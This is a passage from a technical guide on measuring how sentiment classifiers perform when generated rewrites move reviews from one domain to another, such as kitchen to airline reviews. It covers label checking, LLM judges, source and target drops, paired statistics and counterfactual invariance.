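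If all three raters read a rewrite as positive when the intended label was negative, it is still a usable positive airline review. The tester can correct its label and use it to measure accuracy, but has to drop the pair from an invariance test.

### When the same word means the opposite

Even if the generator changes only the domain, the sentiment label can become wrong, because the sentiment of words like "sharp" depends on the domain. In the classic example, from *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002), "unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot.

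Kitchen reviews also contain phrases whose sentiment can change with the domain. "Heats up in seconds" is praise for a pan, but if the generator writes "The cabin heats up in seconds" and keeps the positive label, the label is wrong. If a rater corrects the label to negative, the text becomes a good test of whether the classifier treats fast heating as positive in every domain, but it is no longer a domain counterfactual of the original. The generator could also write "The cabin cools down in seconds", which is still positive. This follows an instruction to preserve the sentiment, but it removes the phrase that might have misled the classifier.

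A careful set of domain counterfactuals will contain few words whose sentiment changes between domains, and will miss the failures those words cause. Most words keep their sentiment, so a tester can cover the exceptions with a small separate set. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) notes, for example, that "excellent" is positive and "death" negative in most contexts. To build the set, the tester could list the phrases that express opinion in kitchen reviews, look up how passengers use them in the unlabelled airline reviews, and have people write and label about 50 short texts using the ones whose sentiment changes. The tester should report accuracy on this set separately from the main result, because nobody knows how often such phrases occur in practice.

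Film reviews pose a further problem because they can describe unpleasant things in films the reviewer liked. Turney classified reviews by averaging how strongly their phrases were associated with "excellent" and with "poor". The method was right for 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews. One reviewer who gave *The Matrix* five stars loved how a character's slow way of speaking made him seem "even more evil", but the method scored "more evil" as strongly negative. Turney's explanation is that a good film often contains unpleasant things, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car. If a generator turned this review into an airline review by replacing the villain with an equally evil flight attendant, it would preserve the wording but reverse the verdict. A prompt for rewriting film reviews should therefore ask the generator to preserve the reviewer's verdict on the film,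 not the mood of the scenes.

### Automatic filters and the cases they delete

A sentiment model can check the labels faster than a person can read hundreds of texts, but deleting every rewrite where its prediction differs from the label is risky. If the model was trained on kitchen reviews, airline reviews are out of domain for it too, and it will probably misclassify many of the same texts as the classifier under test.

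If the tester uses the classifier itself as the filter, it agrees with the label on every surviving text, and its measured accuracy is 100%. A different model distorts the measured accuracy less, by an amount that depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose 900 rewrites have the right label and the classifier misreads 180 of them, so its accuracy is 80%. The filter misreads 90 of the 900 and deletes them. If the two models' errors are independent, the classifier also misread about 18 of those 90, and its measured accuracy stays at 80%. If the classifier also misread 72 of the 90, it is left with 108 errors on 810 texts, and its measured accuracy rises to 86.7%. In that case, the filter has removed 40% of the errors that the test was supposed to find.

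Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, measured how badly such a model can do on generated text, though for toxicity rather than sentiment. They trained a classifier on reader comments from a news platform and tested it on text that GPT-3 wrote in response to two sets of prompts. One set was sentences from the web. The other came from a template in which a member of some profession makes a "creative, but hateful" statement (or a controversial, offensive or aggressive one) in a heated conversation.

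Against human labels, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of texts it flags that are toxic, was 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second, where 1 is perfect. Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, also did poorly, with a kappa with human raters of 0.36 on the first set and 0.15 on the second. F1 depends on how common toxic texts are, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, and sentiment is probably easier to judge than toxicity. Still, a filter's accuracy on generated text can't be inferred from its accuracy on ordinary text, and can change a good deal from one prompt to another.

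Another of their experiments suggests one way this happens. They had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in a training set and to the harmless comments in a test set. The resulting classifier labelled only 6% of the test set correctly, because it had learned to look for bad grammar. The experiment was deliberately extreme, but a milder version could occur in reviews. If angry customers type carelessly and the generator writes neatly, a filter that associates careless typing with complaints will delete neatly written ones. Zheng and colleagues tried training methods meant to prevent such shortcuts, but found no significant improvement unless they tuned the methods on labelled samples of the generated text.

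Automatic checks are more useful for the domain, because the tester has plenty of real airline and kitchen reviews to train a domain classifier on, and these reviews don't need sentiment labels. But the classifier may reject a good airline review about a lost suitcase because it never mentions a flight.

Fluency is hard to measure. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it accepted jumbled words. They had more success with the probability that a language model gives a sentence, corrected for length and compared with the same figure for the original. This measure largely agreed with human ratings for the three attacks that people judged, but a program that produced incoherent text occasionally scored better than the original reviews. Generated reviews may also score well simply because a language model wrote them.

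### Labelling a tenth of the texts by hand

A compromise is to have people label a few rewrites and train a model to label the rest. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, did this with a model that takes the original text, its label and the altered version, and predicts the altered version's label. This is easier than labelling a text in isolation, because the model can base its prediction on what changed. For example, it can learn that adding "supposed to be" to "This movie is great" tends to reverse the sentiment. Their best version also uses the sentiment classifier's predictions for both texts.

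The researchers altered short film-review texts in ways such as negating, inserting and deleting words. People labelled 100 of the altered texts, and the pair model labelled another 900. They then trained a sentiment classifier on all 1,000 and compared it with classifiers trained on labels from other sources. These are the error rates on reviews from two domains that none of the training data came from:

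| Source of the labels | Yelp reviews | Amazon clothing reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No altered texts at all | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| Assume the label is unchanged (except after negation) | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| Trust the existing classifier | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Pair model, best version | 10.4% | 12.9% |

Assuming that labels stay the same or trusting the existing classifier's labels made the classifier slightly worse than leaving out the altered texts. The pair model did about as well as labelling everything by hand in tests on altered film reviews. Some of its advantage in the table comes from the choice of texts, since the best version also generated examples that the model was unsure about.

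Balashankar and colleagues also used the CheckList tests to check how closely the error rate on automatically labelled texts matched the true error rate. This comparison matters more to a tester, but on the original tests the pair model brought no significant improvement over using the training data alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for drift in the automatic labels or examine the quality of the altered texts. Their edits are also much smaller than a change of domain, which can replace a third of a review.

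### Language models as label checkers

A general language model hasn't learned sentiment from kitchen reviews alone, so it should suffer less from the shift than a small classifier, but people still have to measure its errors. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had five language models rewrite texts to reverse their labels, then compared 15 judge models with human raters on how often the label had really changed. The judges that most often came closest to the human raters were from a different model family than the generator and had not been trained on the dataset. Judges trained on the dataset classified ordinary texts better but were among the worst at judging the rewrites. Even the best judge differed from the human raters by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

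The judges appear to have counted far too many successful sentiment reversals among short film reviews. This assumes that the reported gaps are people's figures minus the judges'. The paper describes the opposite subtraction, but that would put the judges above 100% for some datasets. In one case, people found the requested sentiment in 62% of the rewrites, while every judge put the figure between 84% and 88%. The human figure rests on only 45 texts and the judges' figures apparently on several hundred, so some of the gap could be chance. But the judges overestimated the success rate in nine of the ten combinations of generator and method. An airline that relied on such a judge would accept many rewrites with the wrong sentiment.

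Newer models do better on some tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates held for all of them. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole papers, since pairs from one paper aren't independent. The airline could likewise resample each original review together with all its rewrites.

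In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge used to evaluate AI agents that handle transactions detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures at all. No formula can correct a zero like that, and the paper concludes that the true rate cannot be inferred from it without independent human data. Likewise, if a language model finds no wrong labels in 500 airline rewrites, the tester should first find out what share of wrong labels it detects. They can deliberately mislabel 50 texts and count how many the model catches, though planted errors are likely to be easier to spot than natural ones. The result may not hold for another generator or domain, because the judge's error rates may differ there.

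A language model is most useful for deciding what people should read first. Suppose it checks 2,000 rewrites and flags 200 as mislabelled. People read all 200 and find that 120 have wrong labels. They also read a random 300 of the remaining 1,800 and find 12 wrong labels, or 4%, which suggests about 72 in all 1,800. The total share of wrong labels is therefore about 9.6%, whereas counting only those found among the flagged texts would give 6%. After the tester corrects the 120, about 4% of the unflagged texts are still mislabelled, and a classifier with 95% accuracy will appear to score 91.4% on them.

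## Measuring the drop in accuracy and finding its cause

Once people have checked the labels, the tester can run the classifier. Suppose it gets 90% of kitchen reviews right but only 75% of the airline ones. The tester can't tell from those two scores alone whether accuracy dropped because the classifier failed to transfer, because the airline reviews are harder to classify, or because of the way the generator writes.

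### The source drop and the target drop

In their 2023 study of robustness, Calderon and colleagues work with three scores. $SS$ is the score of a classifier trained and tested on the source domain, $ST$ that of the same classifier on the target domain, and $TT$ that of a classifier trained and tested on the target domain. The source drop, the target drop and the in-domain difference are then

$$SD = SS - ST, \qquad TD = TT - ST, \qquad IDD = SS - TT,$$

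so that $SD = TD + IDD$. The in-domain difference shows how much harder the target domain is, even for a classifier trained there.

In their example, a classifier scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on a new one, a source drop of 15. If a classifier trained on the new domain scores 80 there, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points reflect a harder domain. If that second classifier scores 70 instead, the target drop is −5. The original classifier then does better on the new domain than the one trained on it, so it would be odd to attribute the 15-point loss to a failure to transfer.

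The full example has three domains, A, B and C, with home scores of 90, 80 and 70:

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B | A | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| B | C | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| C | A | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C | B | 75 | −5 | 5 |

The source drop and the target drop both average 2.5 points. The averages must be equal because each domain serves equally often as source and as target. But over the three moves to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. The move from C to A has the opposite problem, because the classifier gains 10 points and nobody would suspect a fault, yet it is 10 points less accurate than a classifier trained on A.

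A negative target drop may be noise, but it can also have other causes. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model trained on elementary maths that can solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate set learns nothing. For an airline, the most likely cause is a shortage of labels. In the 2023 study, all domains within a task have the same amount of training data, but an airline might train its own classifier on 300 reviews and compare it with a kitchen classifier trained on 10,000. $TT$ would then probably be low, and the target drop would look better than it should.

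A bad training run has the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compared ways to train text classifiers, and 20 of 264 runs collapsed with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters. It's safer to train the reference classifier several times.

An airline without labels can't compute $TT$, but it can compare how often common words occur in its own reviews and in the kitchen reviews. For fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, Calderon and colleagues found that a standard measure of this difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. That is enough to guess which of several customers' domains will have the largest drop, but not how large it will be.

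### What 14,000 natural shifts showed

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in over 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven tasks ranging from sentiment to summarisation, using ordinary text from different domains rather than rewrites. The sentiment task uses reviews from six domains, five of them types of Amazon product and the sixth airlines. Each domain has 10,000 training reviews. The scores are F1, which should be close to accuracy because the classes are balanced.

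RoBERTa-large averaged 95.8 within domains and 92.8 across them, a loss of 3 points, but its worst source drop was 13.9 and its worst target drop was 19.8. DeBERTa-large, a somewhat newer model, lost 2.1 points on average, and its worst source and target drops were both about 10.

RoBERTa's worst target drop was 19.8 points, and none of its source drops exceeded 13.9. The in-domain difference for the shift with the worst target drop was therefore at most $13.9 - 19.8 = -5.9$, which means the target domain was at least 5.9 points easier than the source. Measuring only the source drop would have understated the failure by at least that much.

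In general, though, Calderon and colleagues argue that challenge sets, whose examples are chosen or built to be difficult, overstate the problem of domain shift, because much of the source drop comes from the difficulty of the target. They measured how much of the variation in source drops the in-domain difference explains, as an R-squared between 0 and 1. For fine-tuned models it was 0.96 in question generation and 0.83 in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.34 in sentiment. Of the seven tasks, only aspect-based sentiment analysis, which labels the opinion on each feature of a product, had a lower figure (0.27). So the difficulty of the target is less likely to explain a large source drop in a fine-tuned sentiment classifier than in fine-tuned models for most other tasks.

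When the researchers kept RoBERTa-base's word representations fixed during training, its average score within domains stayed at 95.1, but its worst target drop on sentiment shrank from 19.2 to 13.0. This suggests that ordinary training fits the representations too closely to the source domain's vocabulary. More training data reduced the worst drops in classification but left the average drop unchanged. The lowest score across domains also fluctuated considerably during training, even after the average settled. Two versions of a kitchen classifier with the same score on kitchen reviews may therefore perform quite differently on airline reviews, so the tester should test the exact version that the airline will run.

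Because the classes are balanced, these figures are somewhat optimistic for an airline that gets mostly complaints. When the researchers let the share of unanswerable questions vary by domain in question answering, RoBERTa-large's worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7, while its average drop barely changed.

Small fine-tuned classifiers remain relevant, although RoBERTa dates from 2019 and the newest language models in the study are from 2023. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small fine-tuned classifiers matched or beat prompted language models on the film-review sentences of SST-2, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

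Newer results also show that testing with a single source domain can be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* tests a method in which a language model writes the classifier and the pretrained encoder underneath stays fixed. Trained on SST-2, this method scored 3 to 5 points below a rival on IMDB and Yelp reviews. In a follow-up with six training sets, the two methods performed equally well. The deficit came from training on SST-2 and on another set built from Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

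### Separating the rewriting from the domain

Same-domain rewrites, such as the review of a pan turned into a review of a kettle, show how much of a drop comes from the rewriting. Here are some invented results for 1,000 kitchen reviews:

| Version of the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| Rewritten as another kitchen review | 90% |
| Rewritten as an airline review | 84% |

The middle row shows that 4 points of the 10-point drop come from rewriting and 6 from the change of domain. Without that row, the tester would attribute all 10 points to domain shift.

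This control is a proposal for domain counterfactuals, not an established procedure, but closely related controls exist. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) studies whether classifiers can still infer a researcher's native language from an abstract. It uses language models to rewrite abstracts from three periods, which tests whether the smoother style alone removes the signal, separately from any change in subject or authors. No model classified text that it had rewritten itself.

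Rewriting can raise accuracy, which makes the control more important. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) had two small language models paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews without changing their sentiment. A RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets got 82.2% of the originals right, but 88.0% of one model's paraphrases and 86.0% of the other's. Shroff attributes the increase to the removal of odd formatting and personal idioms, which leaves shorter and more typical expressions of sentiment. If an airline's generator had the same effect, a 6-point gain from rewriting could hide a 6-point loss from the domain, and the classifier would seem to have passed.

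Part of the gain in accuracy may come from fewer neutral answers, since the classifier has a neutral class and the reviews do not. Shroff also reports that 573 predictions changed, 291 for the better and 282 for the worse, which would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points. The 291 is probably the net gain, since that would be 5.8% of 5,000. Shroff reports no human check that the paraphrases kept their sentiment.

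The opposite effect is also plausible. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that classifiers trained on real text are less confident about machine-written text because their training data didn't contain its peculiarities. The direction of the effect probably depends on the classifier and the generator. In Shroff's experiment, one model's paraphrases raised RoBERTa's accuracy and lowered that of the word-list scorer VADER.

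### Rewriting twice

A kettle review may be too mild a control if the generator changes less text than it would for an airline review. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead rewrite the text and then rewrite it back. They developed this method for reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. In the airline example, the generator would turn a kitchen review into an airline review, then turn that back into a kitchen review. The tester would compare these two rewrites, so that both texts come from the generator.

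In one experiment, the researchers knew the right answer was no effect, because a reward model's score should not depend on whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did, and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score when they compared originals with rewrites. When they compared rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, the effect was close to zero.

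They also measured how a review's length affects DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates were both near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers increased the share of long reviews in their sample that were positive.

The method assumes that the generator's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the classifier's score without interacting with the domain. Neither assumption is certain here. Airline reviews might come out more formal than kitchen ones, and each pass through the generator might smooth the text further. Using accuracy also complicates the second assumption, because the same small change in score can change the predicted label of a borderline review but not of a clear one. Comparing the average score for the correct label as well would help.

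Rewriting twice has one advantage over the kettle review. If the airline version has lost the original complaint, the version rewritten from it has probably lost the complaint too. Both will then have the wrong label, and the error will largely cancel out when the two are compared. A tester who can afford it should run both controls. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 in 2024 for two rounds of rewriting on 25,000 film reviews, so the cost for 1,000 reviews is small.

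### Counting pairs

The 6 points between the two kinds of rewrite come from the same 1,000 reviews, so the tester can compare them pair by pair. Suppose the counts are these:

| | Airline version right | Airline version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen rewrite right** | 820 | 80 |
| **Kitchen rewrite wrong** | 20 | 80 |

Only the pairs where the two results differ affect the drop. With $b$ pairs going from right to wrong, $c$ going from wrong to right, and $n$ pairs in all,

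$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{95\% margin} \approx \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\,.$$

Here the drop is $(80-20)/1000$, or 6 points, and the margin is $1.96\sqrt{96.4}/1000$, or about 2 points. If the tester treated the two sets as separate samples, the margin would be about 3 points. Pairing narrows the margin because a review that is hard to classify tends to be hard in both versions.

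McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether a difference could be due to chance. Its statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, is 36 here, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With only 100 reviews and the same proportions (8 pairs one way and 2 the other), the drop is still 6 points, but the margin of error is also about 6, so a test of that size would detect only a large failure.

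Both counts are worth reporting, not just the difference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports both for language models that must find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. In one condition, after a step in each of 285 records was reworded, GPT-4.1 went from right to wrong on 12 records and from wrong to right on 16. By the formula above, that is a gain of 1.4 points with a margin of 3.6, so there is no detectable change in accuracy, even though 28 results changed. Individual changes matter to an airline that cares about stable predictions, and in the invented example the classifier's prediction changes in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, or 10%.

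The tester should also split the counts by label. Suppose half of the test reviews are negative, and the 6-point drop comes from a 12-point drop on negative reviews and no drop on positive ones. If 70% of the airline's real reviews are negative, the overall drop there would be 8.4 points.

The margin reflects only the choice of reviews, not differences between training runs of the classifier or between generators. It is valid only if the labels are right. If wrong labels are more common among the airline rewrites than among the kitchen ones, the tester needs to correct each accuracy separately before subtracting. The tester also still has to treat several airline versions of one review as a group.

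### Finding out why the pairs failed

After subtracting the effect of rewriting, the tester doesn't know what caused the remaining 6 points. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewritten texts to study language models as judges, splits the difference between two paired scores into four parts. In the airline's case, these would be the intended change of domain, accidental changes in sentiment, other unintended changes such as length or tone, and random variation. Subtracting the effect of a same-domain rewrite removes only the effect of unintended changes that both versions share.

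The most direct way to sort the 80 pairs that went from right to wrong is to read them. If 30 have the wrong sentiment label, for instance, the classifier didn't fail on those. Some of the airline reviews that count as right will also have wrong labels. The tester should check a sample of those before recalculating the drop, because checking only the failures would make the classifier look better than it is.

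For the genuine failures, the tester can put the original words back one at a time. Suppose the classifier labels "The kettle leaks and the lid sticks" correctly but labels "The tray table wobbles and the blind sticks" as positive. If changing "wobbles" to "leaks" restores the right answer, the classifier probably doesn't treat wobbling as a fault. If changing "tray table" to "kettle" restores it, the classifier has learned to rely on the product's name. These swaps can produce odd sentences, such as one about a leaking tray table, so the results are only clues and shouldn't count towards the accuracy. But if 25 of the 50 genuine failures disappear when the product's name changes back, the airline has good reason to work on the classifier's reliance on product names.

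A related experiment can estimate how much of the 6 points is due to harder text. The tester also passes the *training* reviews through the generator, then trains one new classifier on kitchen rewrites and another on airline rewrites. The difference in their accuracy on airline rewrites approximates a target drop, without any labelled airline reviews. Both classifiers have seen the generator's style, so neither gains an advantage from it. But the result describes the kitchen training data, not the exact classifier that the airline plans to use.

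### Classifiers that learn from a prompt

A language model can also classify reviews from an instruction and a few labelled examples in its prompt. The domain of those examples serves as its source domain. The source drop is the difference in accuracy between kitchen and airline reviews when the prompt contains kitchen examples. The target drop is the difference in accuracy on the same airline reviews when the prompt contains airline examples instead of kitchen ones. The target drop is easier to measure this way, because the airline needs to label only a handful of its own reviews to use as examples, and the rewrites can serve as the test set.

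For sentiment, the domain of the prompt examples seems to matter little. Calderon and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with four examples and tested it on airline, beauty and book reviews. It averaged 95.2 with examples from the test domain and 94.7 with examples from another. The best fine-tuned model scored 95.5 when trained on the test domain and 91.7 when trained on another. GPT-4's worst source drop was 11 points but its worst target drop was only 2, so nearly all of the 11 points reflect a harder domain. Each domain had only 200 test reviews, so small differences are unreliable.

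Other tasks are more sensitive. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave models five examples and asked them to tell two genres apart, such as news and reviews, or to tell human from machine-written text. The test texts stayed the same, while the examples were either on the same topic or on different ones. The differences between the first two columns are therefore target drops:

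| Model and task | Same-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic examples, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, genre | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, genre | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o, machine-written text | 82.8% | 65.2% | 85.2% |

The prompt is probably one reason for the contrast with sentiment. Calderon and colleagues told the models to classify sentiment as negative or positive, a task language models have already learned. Roussinov and colleagues deliberately left out any description of the classes, so the models had to infer the task from the examples, and a difference in topic could mislead them. An airline that asks for "positive" or "negative" is closer to the first case, but one that sorts reviews into "escalate" and "ignore" and explains these labels only through examples is closer to the second.

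The detailed instructions told the models to ignore the topic and look at features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure. These instructions narrowed the gap, but it is unclear by how much, because Roussinov and colleagues report same-topic accuracy only for the plain prompt, and the detailed instructions might have raised that accuracy too. The models are from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

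Some systems prompt the model with the labelled examples most similar to each review, so a rewrite changes the examples as well as the review. *Contrast Matters* (2026) shows that this can affect accuracy, though its evidence comes from translation, parsing and database queries, not classification. Models trained with similar examples in their prompts did worse on inputs that had no close match, and were more likely to copy an answer from an example. A tester can separate the two changes by running the airline rewrites once with the examples chosen for the original kitchen reviews and once with newly chosen ones.

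### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Most classifiers produce a score, and a chosen threshold determines which reviews count as negative. The airline might send a review to its complaints desk if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.9 of being negative. AUROC, a common summary of performance, doesn't depend on the threshold. For the airline, it would be the probability that a random negative review gets a higher score than a random positive one. If the change of domain raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but many positive reviews could cross the threshold and be sent to the complaints desk.

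In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large to detect machine-written text in nine domains, tested it on a tenth, and repeated this until each of the ten had been the test domain. AUROC averaged 0.934, against 0.982 when the detector had seen every domain in training. The drop was larger when the threshold was set so that only 1% of human texts triggered a false alarm. The detector then caught 58.8% of machine-written texts, down from 80.1%.

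Even that figure overstates the detector's performance, because the threshold was reset for each new domain. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have misclassified most of them. The 1% threshold is also hard to set precisely, because each domain had at most 500 human texts and the threshold depended on about five of them.

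If accuracy drops on the airline rewrites but AUROC holds, the classifier still ranks the reviews well, and the airline may only need a new threshold. If AUROC drops too, changing the threshold won't fully fix the classifier. Shen and colleagues got a modest improvement by adapting their detector with ten labelled texts per class from the new domain. The share of machine-written texts it caught rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and to 69.0% when they combined the adapted and original detectors.

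Another common remedy is to have a person read the cases the classifier is uncertain about. When Shroff excluded the 14% of original Yelp reviews on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.6, accuracy on the rest rose from 82.2% to 88.9%, although he chose that cut-off on the same reviews. This remedy would have done almost nothing for the detector, because 99.4% of its probabilities on unfamiliar domains were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 31% of those confident predictions were wrong. The tester should therefore check how often the classifier is wrong when it is confident, separately for the original reviews and for each kind of rewrite. The tester should choose any new threshold using real, labelled airline reviews, because one chosen on rewrites may suit only the generator's style.

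## Whether failures on generated text predict failures on real text

A 6-point drop on airline rewrites matters to an airline only if its passengers' own reviews would cause a similar drop. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this for sentiment classifiers. Existing work offers a theory of when passing an invariance test should help on real text, and some evidence from related problems.

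### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that an invariance test looks for. Let $Z$ be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would exist if $Z$ had the value $z$ and everything else stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

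$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

ignoring cases that have probability zero. A review and its rewrite are an attempt to produce one such pair, and a thousand pairs check the equation in a thousand places.

Not every classifier with this property is safe under domain shift. Veitch and colleagues show that the property's guarantees depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

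Star ratings are an example of the first case. A critic's opinion of a film shapes the review, and so does the genre, since reviews of comedies mention different actors from reviews of romances. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and the only horror films with that many are excellent. A classifier can then learn that horror vocabulary means a high rating, and this pattern will no longer hold when the classifier has to rate all horror films.

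An invariant classifier avoids this error because it relies only on the parts of the text that genre doesn't affect. Its accuracy is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,P(f(X)=y \mid Y=y),$$

and the second factor stays the same when the link between genre and rating changes. If the share of each rating also stays the same, so does the accuracy. This is about as good a guarantee as a tester could hope for.

In the second case, the text causes the label. An example is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review, since readers see the text before they vote. Let $Z$ now be the review's sentiment, and suppose that book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more often. Positive reviews will then look more helpful than they are. An invariant classifier ignores sentiment and uses, say, the amount of detail.

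Here the guarantee needs more assumptions. If book buyers add a fixed bonus to every review's votes, the best invariant classifier in the training domain is also the best one in the target domain. But if book buyers reward long reviews and shoe buyers reward short ones, the same text deserves different labels in the two domains, and invariance doesn't help. The theorem also requires that sentiment has no real effect on helpfulness through the text. That assumption could easily be false, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which readers find helpful.

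Predicting airline passengers' star ratings is closer to the first case. Predicting which reviews the airline's staff will mark "escalate" belongs to the second, because the staff read the text before deciding. If they escalate for different reasons than the kitchen company's staff did, a test on rewrites will miss that difference, because each rewrite keeps the label that the kitchen staff gave.

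### Where the theory stops short of the airline

The theorem covers shifts in which the link between $Z$ and the label changes but every value of $Z$ already appears in the training data. It would apply if a shop's customers reviewed more books this year than last, but not if a kitchen classifier trained without flight reviews were used on them. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating $Z$ as a domain label for this reason. The theory therefore supports testing on rewrites in general, but it doesn't guarantee that a kitchen classifier with perfectly stable predictions will be accurate on real airline reviews.

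A classifier that fails the test isn't always faulty, either. Some words depend on both the opinion and the subject, as "sharp" does for knives. An invariant classifier has to ignore such words, even if they would improve its predictions in every domain where it will be used. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is not necessarily the classifier with the best worst-case performance. The two are the same only under further conditions, chiefly that such words add no information about the label.

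Their experiments come close to linking invariance tests with accuracy on real text. They trained BERT to predict helpfulness on Amazon clothing reviews, arranged so that only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful. They then varied this percentage in the test sets. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell as the percentage rose, and at 80% it was worse than chance.

The researchers also trained versions of BERT with a penalty for letting sentiment influence the output. The penalty can compare the classifier's outputs for positive and negative reviews overall, which suits helpfulness votes, or only among reviews with the same label, which suits labels that cause the text. With the right form, BERT's predictions changed less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, and its accuracy dropped less across the test sets, though it lost a little accuracy on reviews like its training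 data. With the wrong form, its predictions could become more sensitive to the swaps.

The same treatment improved results on both the stress test and real reviews. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling clothing reviews, so vocabulary changed far less than it would between reviews of kitchens and reviews of flights.

The theory also suggests a check that needs no generated text. If the label causes the text, then among reviews with the same true rating, an invariant classifier's scores should have the same distribution in every product category. A software company with labelled reviews from several customers can plot these distributions quickly. If the causal assumptions hold, a difference between the distributions shows that the classifier isn't invariant, but a match doesn't prove that it is, because individual predictions can change while the distributions stay the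 same.

### Evidence that rewrites carry real domain information

Training on DoCoGen's rewrites improved accuracy on real reviews, whereas training on CAT-Gen's improved accuracy almost only on CAT-Gen's own output. Calderon and colleagues measured DoCoGen's improvement for 12 shifts among the four domains whose unlabelled text it had been trained on, and for eight shifts to book and restaurant reviews, neither of which was in its training data.

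| Added to the 100 labelled reviews | Average, 12 shifts | Average, 8 shifts to unseen domains | Kitchen to airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 80.5% | 72.5% |
| Random words masked and refilled, no domain given | 79.0% | 81.5% | 70.6% |
| Random words masked and refilled for a given domain | 79.5% | 81.9% | 70.3% |
| DoCoGen rewrites | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| DoCoGen rewrites, filtered | 81.8% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
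| Matching real reviews from the target domain | 86.6% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

The second and third rows matter because a classifier trained on so few examples might benefit from almost any additional text. On the shift from kitchen to airline reviews, random rewriting lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while DoCoGen raised it by 8.7. This difference is hard to explain unless DoCoGen's rewrites capture some real features of airline reviews. Another method, which trains the classifier to remove domain information from its internal representation, reached 81.0% on the same shift without any rewrites. The useful information is presumably in the unlabelled airline reviews, and rewriting is one way to make it available to the classifier.

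Most of the improvement on the unseen domains seems to have come from more varied text. DoCoGen added 1.6 points, but random masking with a target domain added 1.4. Only the filtered rewrites were clearly better than random masking, by 0.9 points.

The last row gives the result of adding real reviews instead of rewrites. For each training review, the researchers added the most similar real review in the target domain with the same label. This raised the 12-shift average by 7.8 points, compared with 2.7 for the unfiltered rewrites, so the rewrites produced about a third of the gain from real reviews. In the kitchen-to-airline case, they produced three quarters of it.

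When Calderon and colleagues increased the number of labelled reviews, the rewrites stopped helping once the plain classifier's accuracy levelled off above about 85%. They infer that classifiers trained on few examples rely most on spurious correlations, which the rewrites correct. A commercial classifier is probably well above 85% already, so its remaining errors may be of a kind that DoCoGen's rewrites don't reproduce.

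### Why good training text can be a poor test

Generated text has to meet a much stricter requirement for testing than for training. The score on a generated test must have a known relation to the score on real text. Training text only has to improve the classifier, which it can do even if it is easier than real text or produces a different mix of failures.

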